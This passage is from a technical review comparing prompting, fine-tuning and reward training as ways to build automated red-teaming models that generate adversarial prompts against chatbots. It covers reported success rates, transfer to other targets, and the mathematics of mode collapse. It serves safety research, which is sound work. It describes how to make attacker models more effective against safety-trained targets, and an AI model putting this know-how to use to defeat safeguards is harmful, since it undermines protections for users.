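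These numbers depend on how well the fine-tuning is done. With LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, the 9B model reached 59.1% on 30 examples, slightly above the prompted model, so fine-tuning overtook prompting with fewer examples. With poor settings, it needs more examples to do so. When Bornschein and colleagues used the same settings for all 23 tasks, the fine-tuned 27B model's accuracy with 150 examples fell from 72.6% to 66.7%, and its lead over prompting shrank from 8 points to 2.5.

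The best fixed combination for plain fine-tuning used 15 passes at every model size. This was the most they tried, so plain fine-tuning might have scored higher with more passes. Fifteen passes over 150 examples is 2,250 updates, compared with the 200 updates that Yin and colleagues made on 1,600 examples.

### How the task moves the crossover

The gap also varied between tasks. On 11 text-classification tasks with 50 to 100 examples each, the 27B model scored 82.5% with prompting and 82.6% with fine-tuning. Prompting on these tasks improved up to 10 or 20 examples, then levelled off.

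A puzzle from Agarwal and colleagues' work on long prompts gave the opposite result. The model reads a string of 20 binary digits and reports after each digit whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. With 300 examples in its prompt, the 27B model got fewer than 2% of the strings right. Fine-tuning on about 100 examples raised this to 100%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much stronger model, got only about 20% right with 100 examples in its prompt.

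For translation from English into Kurdish and Bemba, the combined method was only marginally better than prompting. For translation from those languages into English, both kinds of fine-tuning made the translations slightly worse. Bornschein and colleagues think the models relied on translation skills from their original training, which a few hundred sentence pairs could not improve and might weaken.

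They also reversed the answers to one yes-or-no task, so that the model had to say "no" whenever the true answer was "yes". Prompting did badly on this task, and fine-tuning did much better. Fine-tuning seems to help most when a model lacks the skill or has a habit to unlearn, and least when it can already do the task. The task-inference account of in-context learning predicts the same pattern.

Fine-tuning can also need far more than a few dozen examples to overtake in-context learning. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, a 2025 paper on how models learn from experience, three examples in the prompt matched fine-tuning on 5,000. With more examples, the fine-tuned model kept improving while the prompted one declined, sharply after 900.

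### Fine-tuning on prompts that contain examples

The combined method in the table trains the model to use demonstrations from the task at hand. For each training example, Bornschein and colleagues randomly choose a few others from those already processed and place them before it. The model learns to produce the answers to all of these examples, including the demonstrations. At test time, the prompt again includes demonstrations, so the model can use both them and what it learned in training.

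With very few examples, combining fine-tuning with prompting was usually about as accurate as prompting alone. As the number of examples grew, the combination improved at least as fast as fine-tuning alone. With 150 examples, the 9B model reached 78.7%, well above the 27B model with either method alone and above Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 76.6% when prompted. Bornschein and colleagues estimate that the combination improves accuracy as much as tripling the model's size or using three to ten times as much data.

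In a test on eight of the tasks, most of the benefit came from the first demonstration, and accuracy levelled off or fell after about five. The method was also easier to tune than plain fine-tuning. With one fixed combination of settings, it lost at most 2.7 points, while plain fine-tuning lost up to 9.5.

Some of the advantage may come from repeated training on the same answers. Each update trains the model on the answers to the demonstrations as well as the new example, so it is trained on each answer more often than in plain fine-tuning with the same number of updates. The experiments do not separate this effect from the benefit of having demonstrations in the context.

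Bornschein and colleagues also tried the method on Qwen-3 models. On one task, a 1.7-billion-parameter model using it reached 58%, while a prompted 30-billion-parameter model stayed at about 47%. This is weak support because the task has yes-or-no answers, so both scores are close to what guessing would give.

The choice of demonstrations during training also matters. *Contrast Matters* (2026) compared 32 configurations, using four open models and eight test sets for translation and for turning text into formal queries. Models trained with random demonstrations gained little from closely related ones at test time. Models trained with similar demonstrations did worse when a question had no close neighbours, and they copied answers from the prompt more often. Mixing similar and dissimilar demonstrations avoided both problems.

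### Why prompting levels off

If demonstrations mainly help the model identify the task, a handful may be enough. In the earlier example of doubling a number or adding one to it, the model assigned the correct rule a probability of about 99% after two pairs. A hundred more pairs could add at most one percentage point. Fine-tuning has no such limit, because each further pass can change how the model does the task.

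Bertsch and colleagues suggest a different explanation for tasks where accuracy keeps rising for longer. The model may use attention to look up the demonstrations most similar to the question, rather than learn a general rule from the whole set. To test this, they stopped demonstrations from attending to distant ones in the prompt but let the question attend to all of them. Accuracy stayed nearly the same. If so, more demonstrations help because one of them is more likely to resemble the question, and the benefit shrinks once most questions have a close match. Choosing similar demonstrations for each question should then help less in long prompts, and it did. On Banking-77, a set of customers' questions to a bank, it raised accuracy by 51.5 points with one demonstration and by 4.9 with 1,500.

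Very long prompts can even do harm. Softmax attention gives each part of the prompt a share of a fixed total. Suppose that one demonstration is relevant and its attention score is higher than that of the others by $s$. With $N$ demonstrations, its share is

$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + N - 1}.$$

For $s = 5$, the share falls from 84% with 30 demonstrations to 13% with 1,000. If the number of relevant demonstrations grows in proportion to the rest, their combined share stays the same, but the new ones may mostly repeat what the earlier ones showed. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest redundancy and competition for attention as reasons for the plateau they observed, but tested neither directly.

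*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) gives more direct evidence that length itself can hurt accuracy. It lengthened prompts in two ways. Both improved accuracy at first, but as the prompt kept growing, accuracy fell below that of a prompt with no demonstrations. Poorly suited demonstrations can also mislead the model. In some settings, replacing random demonstrations with ones retrieved from the training set cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%.

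### A test on invented languages

Big-Bench Hard has been public since 2022, so some models may have been trained on its questions. Ghosh and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing six languages. Each consists of the strings that a set of random rules can produce. In one, a symbol at the lowest level becomes "987" or "87" with equal probability, and higher-level rules determine how such pieces combine. The model is given only strings from the language, with no instructions, and has to learn which strings are possible.

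The experiments used 18 open-weight models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, and training sets of 1 to 1,024 strings. Fine-tuning changed all the weights and ran for up to 50 passes over the strings. In-context learning used the same strings in the prompt, repeated up to 16 times. Each method was scored at its best number of passes or repetitions. Repeating the strings made in-context learning worse, since it took up space in the prompt without adding information.

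The obvious score would be the loss on new strings, meaning the average negative log probability per token. But loss can fall without the model learning the rules. If it falls equally on correct strings and on near misses, the model has only learned what the strings look like. Loss also depends on the weights and on the text that comes before the string, both of which differ between the two methods. Ghosh and colleagues therefore changed one token in correct strings to make incorrect ones and measured

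$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Pr\big[\,\ell(s) < \ell(s')\,\big],$$

the probability that a random correct string $s$ has a lower loss than a random incorrect string $s'$. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Because each method judges both kinds of string under the same conditions, the result is comparable between them.

Fine-tuning did better than prompting in most models when they were tested on the language they had learned from, and its lead widened with more examples. Every fine-tuned model eventually passed 0.99, typically with about 512 strings. Scores from prompting varied much more between models. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the family averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Only a few models, including Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, came close to their fine-tuned scores. Larger or newer models were not always better at learning from the prompt.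 Mistral-7B beat Mistral-12B, and Llama-2-7B beat Llama-3.1-8B.

The choice of symbols affected prompting more than fine-tuning. Prompting did worst when Ghosh and colleagues kept the rules but wrote the strings in tokens that are rare in pretraining data. This again suggests that prompting depends heavily on what a model has already learned.

Fine-tuning lost its advantage over in-context learning on related languages with one to five changed rules. Both methods did about equally well there and succeeded only on the closest language. The correlation between their losses on the same strings was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as examples were added.

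Ghosh and colleagues checked part of this on MNLI, a dataset of English sentence pairs. Fine-tuning again did better as examples were added, but this time it also beat in-context learning on types of text absent from the examples. Their results don't cover models above 13 billion parameters or models trained to follow instructions, and most models that a team would use as attackers are trained to follow instructions.

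### Longer prompts and stronger models

A longer context window removes the limit that Mosbach and colleagues ran into, but performance often plateaus well before the window is full. Ghosh and colleagues put up to 1,536 strings, or about 77,000 tokens, in the prompts of models that can read 128,000 tokens. They compared the loss on new strings with the loss on strings already in the prompt, which is roughly a lower bound for the first. In most models the two losses converged, so more examples could not help further. In Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both losses later rose as the prompt grew longer.

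The number of examples at which accuracy levels off depends on the task. With Llama 3.1 8B on the Banking-77 questions, Upasani and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising until there were 50 to 70 examples for each of the 77 categories, or 3,850 to 5,390 in all. On difficult science questions, with worked reasoning as demonstrations, the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B peaked at four demonstrations. In translation, *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) found that gains began to level off between about 16,000 and 65,000 tokens of demonstrations.

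Stronger models make better use of a prompt but do not necessarily benefit from a longer one. On Banking-77, the 70B model was ahead with few examples, but the 8B model caught up as more were added. The 70B model then did worse with the largest number of examples. In tests by Bornschein and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro gained 4 points between 30 and 150 examples, while the prompted Gemma models did not improve.

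*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models, including GPT 5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on prompts of up to 512,000 tokens. Some tasks required the model to learn a pattern from many observations, such as how a chess player tends to move. Accuracy on these tasks sometimes rose at moderate lengths but then fell, even though more observations should make the pattern easier to learn, and many models barely beat simple baselines. Some of the tasks involve forecasting markets, where even a perfect learner might do poorly, but the decline also appeared more generally. One open model inferred from two examples that the answer was always the last number in the input, and ignored the rest. Stronger models have come out since, so the decline may now start at longer prompt lengths.

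The closest recent comparison of the two methods on a large pool of examples is *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (Lu, Jhajj and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to translate from English into Efik, a Nigerian language, with a pool of 1,012 sentence pairs. They scored the translations with chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100. The model scored 19.8 without examples, 27.3 after LoRA training on the whole pool, and 28.4 with only the 25 most relevant pairs in the prompt and no training. With 250 pairs in the prompt it scored 29.3, and adding LoRA training raised that to 30.1.

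Prompting still matched fine-tuning at a thousand examples, far beyond the crossover on Big-Bench Hard. One reason is that the prompt contained a new selection of examples for each sentence, so the model could draw on the whole pool without all of it being in the prompt. However, *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found that this kind of selection, which picks examples by similarity, fails on reasoning tasks.

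The choice of model mattered more than the method. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 33.5 with only five examples, higher than Gemma with LoRA and 250 examples combined. Across all ten languages, Gemini's average rose slowly, from 36.7 with five selected examples to 41.8 with 1,000. Gemma and Llama sometimes failed with 500 or more examples. A team that can prompt a much stronger model than it can train may therefore do better with prompting even past the crossover, although long prompts add to the cost of every call.

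Writing adversarial prompts is more like translation than classification because many different outputs can succeed. The translation results suggest that the value of extra demonstrations depends on how much they add to what the model has already learned. Lu and colleagues found that scores more than doubled for some languages that were rare in the models' training data, whereas Upasani and colleagues found only small gains on a standard translation benchmark. An attacker model that already writes competent adversarial prompts would probably gain little from a hundredth demonstration, unless it contained a new strategy.

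## What each method generalises to beyond its examples

Most of the tests so far used new questions of the same kind as the examples. Two models can score equally on such questions and still differ in what else they can do with the material. Ghosh and colleagues tested for such a difference using related languages, and prompting and fine-tuning tied. Other researchers have used invented facts, which cannot have appeared in any model's original training, and asked for conclusions that follow from the facts but are never stated.

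### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about fictional celebrities, including one that introduces Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time". After training, the model could often answer what Daphne Barrington is known for, but it did no better than chance when asked who directed "A Journey Through Time".

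The training set contained each fact in 30 wordings, all with the name and description in the same order. When the description came first, the 175-billion-parameter model produced the right name for 96.7% of descriptions, but the right description for only 0.1% of names. When the name came first, it produced the right description for 50.0% of names, but the right name for 0.0% of descriptions. It gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Neither a larger dataset nor extra facts written in both orders helped.

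The failure disappeared when the sentence was in the prompt. GPT-3 models of four sizes, the smallest with 350 million parameters, reversed between 97% and 100% of the facts. This test was easy because the prompt gave the sentence just before the question, along with three solved examples.

The training objective suggests why the two methods differ. For a sentence in which $A$ comes before $B$, training minimises

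$$-\log p_\theta(A) - \log p_\theta(B \mid A),$$

while the reverse question depends on $p_\theta(A \mid B)$, which does not appear. Bayes' rule connects the two directions:

$$p(A \mid B) = \frac{p(B \mid A)\,p(A)}{p(B)}.$$

The information is therefore available in principle, but nothing in the training makes the model carry out this calculation. Berglund and colleagues sketch a similar explanation and call the gradient update "myopic". A model with the sentence in its prompt doesn't have this problem, because attention can find $B$ in the text and retrieve the name next to it.

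Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) provide evidence for this account in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on sentences preceded by a copy with some words blanked out, so the model sometimes had to work out $A$ from $B$. Reversal accuracy on the fictional celebrities rose from near zero to 45%, but was 0% when the blanks never covered $A$. Even the successful models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries, because their internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart.

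### The same material in the prompt and in the weights

The fullest comparison is by Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and four main sets of invented facts:

- the fictional celebrities, in 3,600 training examples;
- 100 comparisons between nonsense things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated in 10 examples;
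- 69 pairs of statements from which a third follows, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon";
- 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with real-world relations but nonsense names.

In the articles, for instance, "gruds" stands for dogs, "abmes" for mammals and "rony" for warm-blooded. A model given the statements that gruds are abmes and abmes are rony should infer that gruds are rony. The wrong answer choices were true of other categories, so a model could not pick the right one based only on which words tend to occur together.

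The fine-tuned model was trained on the documents for 200 to 1,000 steps. The prompted model received the documents joined into one long prompt. Both models answered the same questions. For the largest datasets, the prompt included only one document in eight, because longer prompts confused the model. The prompted model therefore had less material than the fine-tuned one, although the documents repeated many facts.

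On reversed questions about the celebrities, the prompted model scored close to 100% and the fine-tuned model close to zero. Each question had four possible names, so guessing would have given 25%. The fine-tuned model did worse than that because it always chose names it had learned to produce after a description. Its low score partly reflects this bias, but Berglund and colleagues' probability test, which compared the correct name with a random one, suggests that the model also failed to infer the reversals.

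Prompting had a smaller lead on the nonsense comparisons. On the paired statements, it did much better than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning still beat chance there, perhaps because word associations alone give the right answer for some kinds of deduction. On the articles, prompting was moderately better overall. Fine-tuning got some reversals right, probably because other facts in the articles pointed to the same answer. Both methods did poorly when the only fact the training material gave about a category was which larger category it belonged to.

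The advantage of prompting also depended on the model and the vocabulary. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, prompting did worse than fine-tuning on some tests, including deductions. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, the larger model's accuracy with prompting fell considerably. In a preliminary test on an invented procedure for transforming formulas, prompting did better with few examples, and fine-tuning improved with more. Both methods handled new combinations of rules about as well as familiar ones, so the differences on facts may not carry over to procedures.

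### Training on inferences made in context

If a model can draw an inference in context, a developer can save the result and train on it. Lampinen and colleagues asked a model to rephrase and reverse individual sentences. They also gave it the whole training set and asked what followed from a particular document combined with the rest. They then fine-tuned on the original documents plus these inferences. Accuracy on the celebrity reversals rose to about the level of prompting, and accuracy on many of the other tests exceeded that level.

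This remedy requires some idea of which inferences the model will need. The rephrasing instructions, for instance, included examples of reversals. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) taught Gemini 2.5 Flash two sets of facts and added inferences for only one. On the other set, the model did no better than after ordinary fine-tuning. It had learned the added conclusions but had not become better at drawing conclusions from what it knew.

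Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers after written reasoning worked better. The model learned to recall relevant facts and combine them, including facts from the set on which it had received no such training. On deductions from the first set, it did about as well as a model with all the documents in its prompt.

Pure reversals remained difficult. To find the person $A$ who fits a description $B$, the model recalled one name after another and checked each against what it remembered about that person, in effect using Bayes' rule. It succeeded well above chance but far less often than with prompting, because it did not always recall the right name and its checks were unreliable.

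*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) attributes these failures to a general tendency of models to learn what the training task needs from a text, but not what a different task would need from it. From a sentence saying that Plato taught Aristotle, a model may learn to answer whom Plato taught but not who taught Aristotle. The paper proposes keeping the original documents and putting the relevant one back in the prompt. This improved results on reversals and navigation tasks, but the experiments always retrieved the right document, and a real search would sometimes miss it.

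### What training on instructions can teach

Fine-tuning can teach more than its examples show. Berglund and colleagues trained Llama models on instructions to give a particular answer to a particular question. The models then gave the instructed answer more than 80% of the time when asked questions that had appeared only in such instructions. Accuracy was below 7% when the instructions named the answer before the question.

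*Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025) extended this from fixed answers to procedures. The goal was for a model to run a short Python function after training only on its source code, without example inputs and outputs. In the most successful method, the model first trains on the code of 100 functions, with 30 worked examples of running each one, and so learns how code relates to behaviour. It then trains on 100 new functions, with only their code. The test gives the model the name of one of these new functions and an input, but not the code.

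Qwen3-14B answered 37% of these questions correctly. Either stage alone had little or no effect, so putting instructions in the training data was not enough. For a model that had completed the first stage, training on the code of one function was about as effective as training on up to 100 worked examples of it. But the first stage used 3,000 worked examples, so needing fewer examples per function only helps a developer who has many procedures to teach. Models also ran the functions more reliably when the code was in the prompt.

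Instructions had a further advantage when the examples were unrepresentative. Cook and colleagues taught GPT-4o invented ciphers that shift letters along the alphabet. When most of the worked examples used the same few shifts, the model did worse on other shifts. Training on the ciphers' code made its performance depend less on the size of the shift, and training on both code and examples gave the best results.

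Fine-tuning can also generalise well beyond its training examples. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reviews several such findings by Betley and colleagues. In one, a model trained to give nineteenth-century bird names behaved as if it lived in the nineteenth century. In another, training on insecure computer code made models behave badly in many unrelated areas. So there is no simple rule that fine-tuning generalises narrowly and prompting broadly. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's general manner and still leave it unable to infer "B is A" from "A is B".

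### Copying the nearest example or applying the rule

Prompting a model with examples does not guarantee that it will use the rule behind them. In most tests, a model that copies a similar example and one that applies the rule give the same answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed a task in which the two give different answers, described in *From Copying to Composition*.

Each prompt defines endings for made-up words. In one, "small" adds *-il*, "big" adds *-or*, "one" adds *-um* and "many" adds *-nak*. The prompt also shows three of the four combinations, including "big one zud", which becomes *zud-or-um*. The model must then form "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives *wug-or-nak*, while copying the ending of the nearest example gives *wug-or-um*. Every prompt has new words and endings, so the model cannot rely on memory.

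If $p_c$ is the probability that a model gives to the copied answer and $p_r$ the probability that it gives to the answer that follows the rule, the copying score is

$$P(\text{copy}) = \frac{p_c}{p_c + p_r}.$$

Of 17 models, six scored 0.70 or more, eight scored 0.30 or less, and three fell in between. The table shows five of the 17. The third column is the share of prompts for which the model ranked the correct form first among four candidates, where guessing gives 25%. The last column is the share for which it wrote the correct form without seeing any candidates.

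| Model | P(copy) | Ranked correct form first | Wrote correct form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 0.80 | 7% | 3% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.58 | 11% | 1% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.21 | 69% | 30% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.09 | 86% | 43% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | 100% | 93% |

Size alone does not explain the differences, since Pythia 12B mostly copied and the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B mostly followed the rule. Picking the right answer was also easier than writing it. OLMo-2 7B usually ranked the correct form higher, but often stopped after one ending when writing the form.

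The models that copied had taken the definitions into account, but the example outweighed them. When Yang and colleagues stopped Pythia 2.8B from attending to the nearest example's ending, the correct form went from about eight times less probable than the copied one to about thirteen times more probable.

Further training could change which answer a model preferred, but the effect was narrow. Yang and colleagues continued training SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, on text that included 3% documents with definitions of word endings followed by exercises in combining them. The model's copying score fell from 0.82 to near zero. Five larger models trained on similar documents also mastered the task but did not reliably improve on other tasks that involve combining rules. Training on exercises in using newly defined labels raised SmolLM2's accuracy by about 17 points on two classification datasets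 with made-up labels, but did not improve its results on the word endings.

All of these models have 13 billion parameters or fewer, and stronger ones may well copy less. However, the narrow effects are consistent with *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2026), a large-scale analysis in which models learned effectively from prompts but had limited success on unfamiliar tasks.

### Two attackers with the same success rate

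None of these experiments involved adversarial prompts, so applying their results to attackers is an inference. An attacker that reads five successful prompts may reword one of them, or it may infer the weakness they share and write a prompt that exploits it in a different way. The judge records a success in either case if the target fails.

Suppose two attackers each succeed on 60% of attempts, one by rewording the five demonstrations and the other by using the principle behind them. If the developer then trains the target to resist the demonstrations and close variants, the first attacker's success rate would probably fall sharply, while the second's might hardly change. A developer who saw only the original success rates could not have predicted this, and might take the first attacker's later failure as proof that the weakness was gone. Rewording is still useful for checking whether a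 fix covers close variants of a known failure.

The usual diversity score would not separate the two attackers either. Rewordings of five very different demonstrations are far from one another, so they score well. Measuring how far each new prompt is from its nearest demonstration would be more informative, as would testing the attacker on behaviours that no demonstration resembles. Yang and colleagues' design suggests a stricter test, using cases where reusing a demonstration would fail but applying the principle could succeed. A target that already resists the demonstrations provides such cases, and transfer to other targets is a further clue.

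The evidence is inconclusive on which method makes an attacker more likely to learn the principle behind its examples. A capable model with the demonstrations in its prompt can compare them and reason about what they share, but a weaker model may just copy the closest one. Supervised fine-tuning only trains the attacker to reproduce the demonstrations' text, so it could learn to write similar prompts without being able to apply the idea behind them in a new setting. Findings on narrow training suggest that fine-tuning might also make the attacker more willing to write adversarial prompts of every kind, which could raise its success rate even if it understands the target's weaknesses no better.

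## Attackers that copy examples and attackers trained on reward

Three experiments have compared prompting, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways to make a language model generate adversarial prompts. In each experiment, reinforcement learning could do far better than copying examples, whether the model saw the examples in its prompt or was fine-tuned on them.

### Three methods and one pool of scored questions

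Perez and colleagues ran the first of these experiments. Their attacker was Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, and their target was a chatbot built on the same model. The attacker wrote questions to open a conversation, and a smaller classifier judged whether the chatbot's reply was offensive. With a one-line instruction and no examples, the attacker wrote 500,000 questions, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

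The other methods built on these scored questions. For prompting, Perez and colleagues put five of them in the attacker's prompt, choosing each with probability proportional to $e^{r/T}$, where $r$ is the judge's score from 0 to 1. At $T = 0.1$, a question with a score of 1 is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen as one with a score of 0. For supervised fine-tuning, they trained the attacker for one pass on 90% of the successful questions. For reinforcement learning, they started from the supervised attacker and added a penalty for drifting from it. They measured diversity with Self-BLEU, which is higher when the questions share more wording.

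| Attacker | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.7% | 42 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 7.7% | 44 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.7% | 50 |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 52 |
| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7% | 79 |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 84 |
| Paid human adversaries | 11.7% | 49 |

Prompting and supervised fine-tuning used the same pool of scored questions, so the two are compared on nearly equal data. Their success rates differed by one percentage point, and the prompted questions were more varied. The attacker trained with reinforcement learning also tried new questions on the target. Its success rate tripled as the penalty weakened, but with the weakest penalty 78% of its questions contained the same word.

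### What reward training aims for

The effect of the penalty follows from the training objective. Let $r(x)$ be the average score of prompt $x$ over the target's possible answers. An attacker that writes prompts with probabilities $p(x)$ is worth

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[r(x)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0),$$

where $p_0$ is again the starting model. Now define

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

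where the constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(p) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the attacker, and the divergence in the second is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when $p = p^*$, as *Active Attacks* also notes. This ideal attacker multiplies the starting model's probability for each prompt by a factor that grows exponentially with the prompt's success rate.

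Suppose that the starting model writes three types of prompt, and that $\beta = 0.2$.

| Type | Share before training | Success rate | Factor $e^{r/0.2}$ | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% | 1 | 44% |
| B | 9% | 20% | 2.7 | 12% |
| C | 1% | 90% | 90 | 44% |

Expected success rises from 2.7% to 42%. Almost all of the gain comes from type C, which the starting model wrote only once in a hundred prompts. An attacker that copies type B, however faithfully, cannot exceed 20%. This limit holds whether the examples of B are in the prompt or in the training data, because the attacker doesn't learn from them that C works better.

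An attacker that copies is limited by its examples, and with good examples of C it could succeed 90% of the time. The judge can help find such examples if a developer samples from the starting model and keeps only the successes. Two thirds of these will be B and one third C. An attacker that imitates this mixture perfectly succeeds 43% of the time, about as often as the reward-trained one. Repeating the process with the new attacker raises the success rate to 68%. This procedure uses only supervised fine-tuning, but it is a crude form of reinforcement learning because the judge's scores on the attacker's own prompts determine what it learns.

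Perez and colleagues did one round of this selection, and the success rate rose only from 3.7% to 8.7%. They trained for a single pass to preserve diversity, so the model probably didn't fully learn to imitate the successful questions. Selection also achieves little if most questions have a similar, small chance of success, because which ones succeed is then mostly luck.

### The source of the examples

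In *No Offense Taken*, a replication on small models, Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023) used a 770-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to attack BlenderBot, an open chatbot. The attacker succeeded 1.67% of the time without examples and 14.7% of the time when its prompt included five of its own earlier questions, again favouring those with high scores.

They then fine-tuned two supervised attackers that differed only in their training data. The first learned from the successes of the attacker without examples and reached a success rate of 3.71%. The second learned from the successes of the prompted attacker and reached 42.05%. Reinforcement learning raised the first to 4.15% and the second to 68.91%. The first presumably gained so little because an attacker that rarely succeeds gets little signal from its rewards. The methods ranked in nearly the same order on two other chatbots. However,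 83% of the lines from the reward-trained attacker contained one particular word, and even before reward training, higher success rates had come with less variety.

The judge's scores can also improve an attacker whose weights never change. Perez and colleagues repeated the prompting experiment with a 7-billion-parameter attacker and varied how strongly the selection favoured high-scoring examples. Without examples, the attacker succeeded 4.3% of the time. With examples, its success rate rose from 5.4% under the weakest selection to 13.4% under the strongest, while diversity stayed nearly constant. The 280-billion-parameter attacker had about the same success rate, 13.4%, after reward training with the strong penalty, but its questions were much less varied. The smaller attacker's questions were also more often offensive in themselves, so some of its gain came from a cruder style.

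Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, compared the methods on a safety-trained target, Google's Gemma-2b-it. The attacker was the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. The two copying methods used examples from public collections of harmful requests rather than scored attempts against the target. The prompted attacker saw five examples at a time, and the supervised attacker trained on 3,003. Lee and colleagues then sent 1,024 prompts from each attacker to Gemma and ten other models.

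| Attacker | Success on Gemma-2b-it | Average on ten other models | Range on those models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 18.31% | 16.7% | 8–27% |
| Supervised, 3,003 public prompts | 3.94% | 1.7% | 0–6% |
| REINFORCE | 98.45% | 9.1% | 0–91% |
| Reward plus a bonus for novelty | 0.00% | 0.0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 11.57% | 13.6% | 4–44% |
| GFlowNet, then supervised on its finds | 85.16% | 49.7% | 23–77% |

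The attacker trained with REINFORCE succeeded against Gemma almost every time, but its prompts never worked on nine of the ten other models. The attacker had converged on nearly identical prompts, which also happened to work on the tenth.

Lee and colleagues trained the most successful attacker across all the models in two stages. They first trained an attacker as a GFlowNet (generative flow network), which learns to produce outputs in proportion to their reward rather than only the highest-reward one, and stored every prompt it wrote. They then fine-tuned the earlier supervised attacker on the stored prompts that scored well and read naturally.

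The second stage is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with the same small model and the same kind of objective as before. Fine-tuning on the public prompts gave 3.94%, while fine-tuning on prompts that reward training had found gave 85.16%. This is the clearest evidence in the three experiments that the large gap is between copying existing examples and learning from reward. Whether the attacker stores what it learned in its prompt or its weights matters less. Supervised fine-tuning was one point ahead of prompting in the Gopher experiment and 14 points behind it here.

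### Why reward training narrows

The formula for the ideal attacker shows one cause of mode collapse. If two prompts are equally likely at the start, the ratio of their probabilities after training is

$$\frac{p^*(x_1)}{p^*(x_2)} = e^{(r(x_1) - r(x_2))/\beta}.$$

For success rates of 90% and 85%, the ratio is 1.3 at $\beta = 0.2$ and 148 at $\beta = 0.01$. With a weak penalty, a slightly higher success rate is enough for one prompt to crowd out the other. In the example with three types, lowering $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.1 raises expected success from 42% to 88%, but type C then makes up 98% of the prompts.

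Training can also narrow an attacker more than the formula requires, because the attacker learns only from the prompts it writes. A batch of 16 prompts from the starting model has an 85% chance of containing none of type C. If a type B prompt succeeds in that batch, the update makes type B more likely, and type C may become even rarer before it has ever earned a reward. Once the attacker stops writing a type of prompt, that type cannot earn a reward, so training cannot bring it back.

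Tava's follow-up study looked for the point in the loop where narrowing begins. From the first iteration, successful prompts were less varied than the attacker's full output. Prompts that most resembled an earlier success worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that most resembled an earlier failure. At each update, the reward therefore favored prompts similar to those that had already worked. The size of the updates explained little of the narrowing. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study had one run per condition and no experiment that changed the reward itself.

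The range of strategies also narrowed. In Tava's earlier study, an automatic classifier sorted successful prompts into seven families. One family was absent from the untrained attacker's 20 successes but made up 63% of successes in the last three training rollouts. Its share varied widely across the three runs, which ended at 79%, 63% and 32%. Part of the measured loss of diversity came from longer prompts, which tend to have more similar embeddings. Comparing prompts of similar length reduced the loss from 37–39% to 28–32%.

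Diversity can rise before it falls. In one of Tava's runs, success on the first attempt rose from 4% to 42% by the fourth round, while diversity was 8% above its initial level. By the twelfth round, success was 85% and diversity had fallen by 37%. Stopping at the fourth round would have kept the variety in that run, but with about half the success rate. In another run, diversity had dropped by 16% by the fourth round and success was only 4%, so no fixed stopping point would have suited both runs.

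### Remedies for mode collapse

A stronger penalty is the simplest way to restore diversity, but it loses much of the gain in success rate. In the Gopher experiment, it brought diversity back to about the level of the human adversaries and cut the success rate from 42.3% to 13.9%.

A bonus for prompts that differ from earlier ones is less reliable. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, an attacker with such a bonus wrote varied prompts that never worked. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* reports that a diversity term sometimes improved both success and variety, but made training less stable, and some runs produced very poor attackers. In *PIPETTE* (2026), which studies attackers that target AI agents, attackers could satisfy the diversity terms just by rewording a few strategies, and their coverage of a separate set of attacks stopped improving during training. The paper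 instead proposes keeping a running record of successful strategies and giving extra reward for prompts that the record does not cover.

GFlowNets change the objective instead. Lee and colleagues minimise

$$\big(\log Z + \log p_\theta(x) - \log R(x)\big)^2,$$

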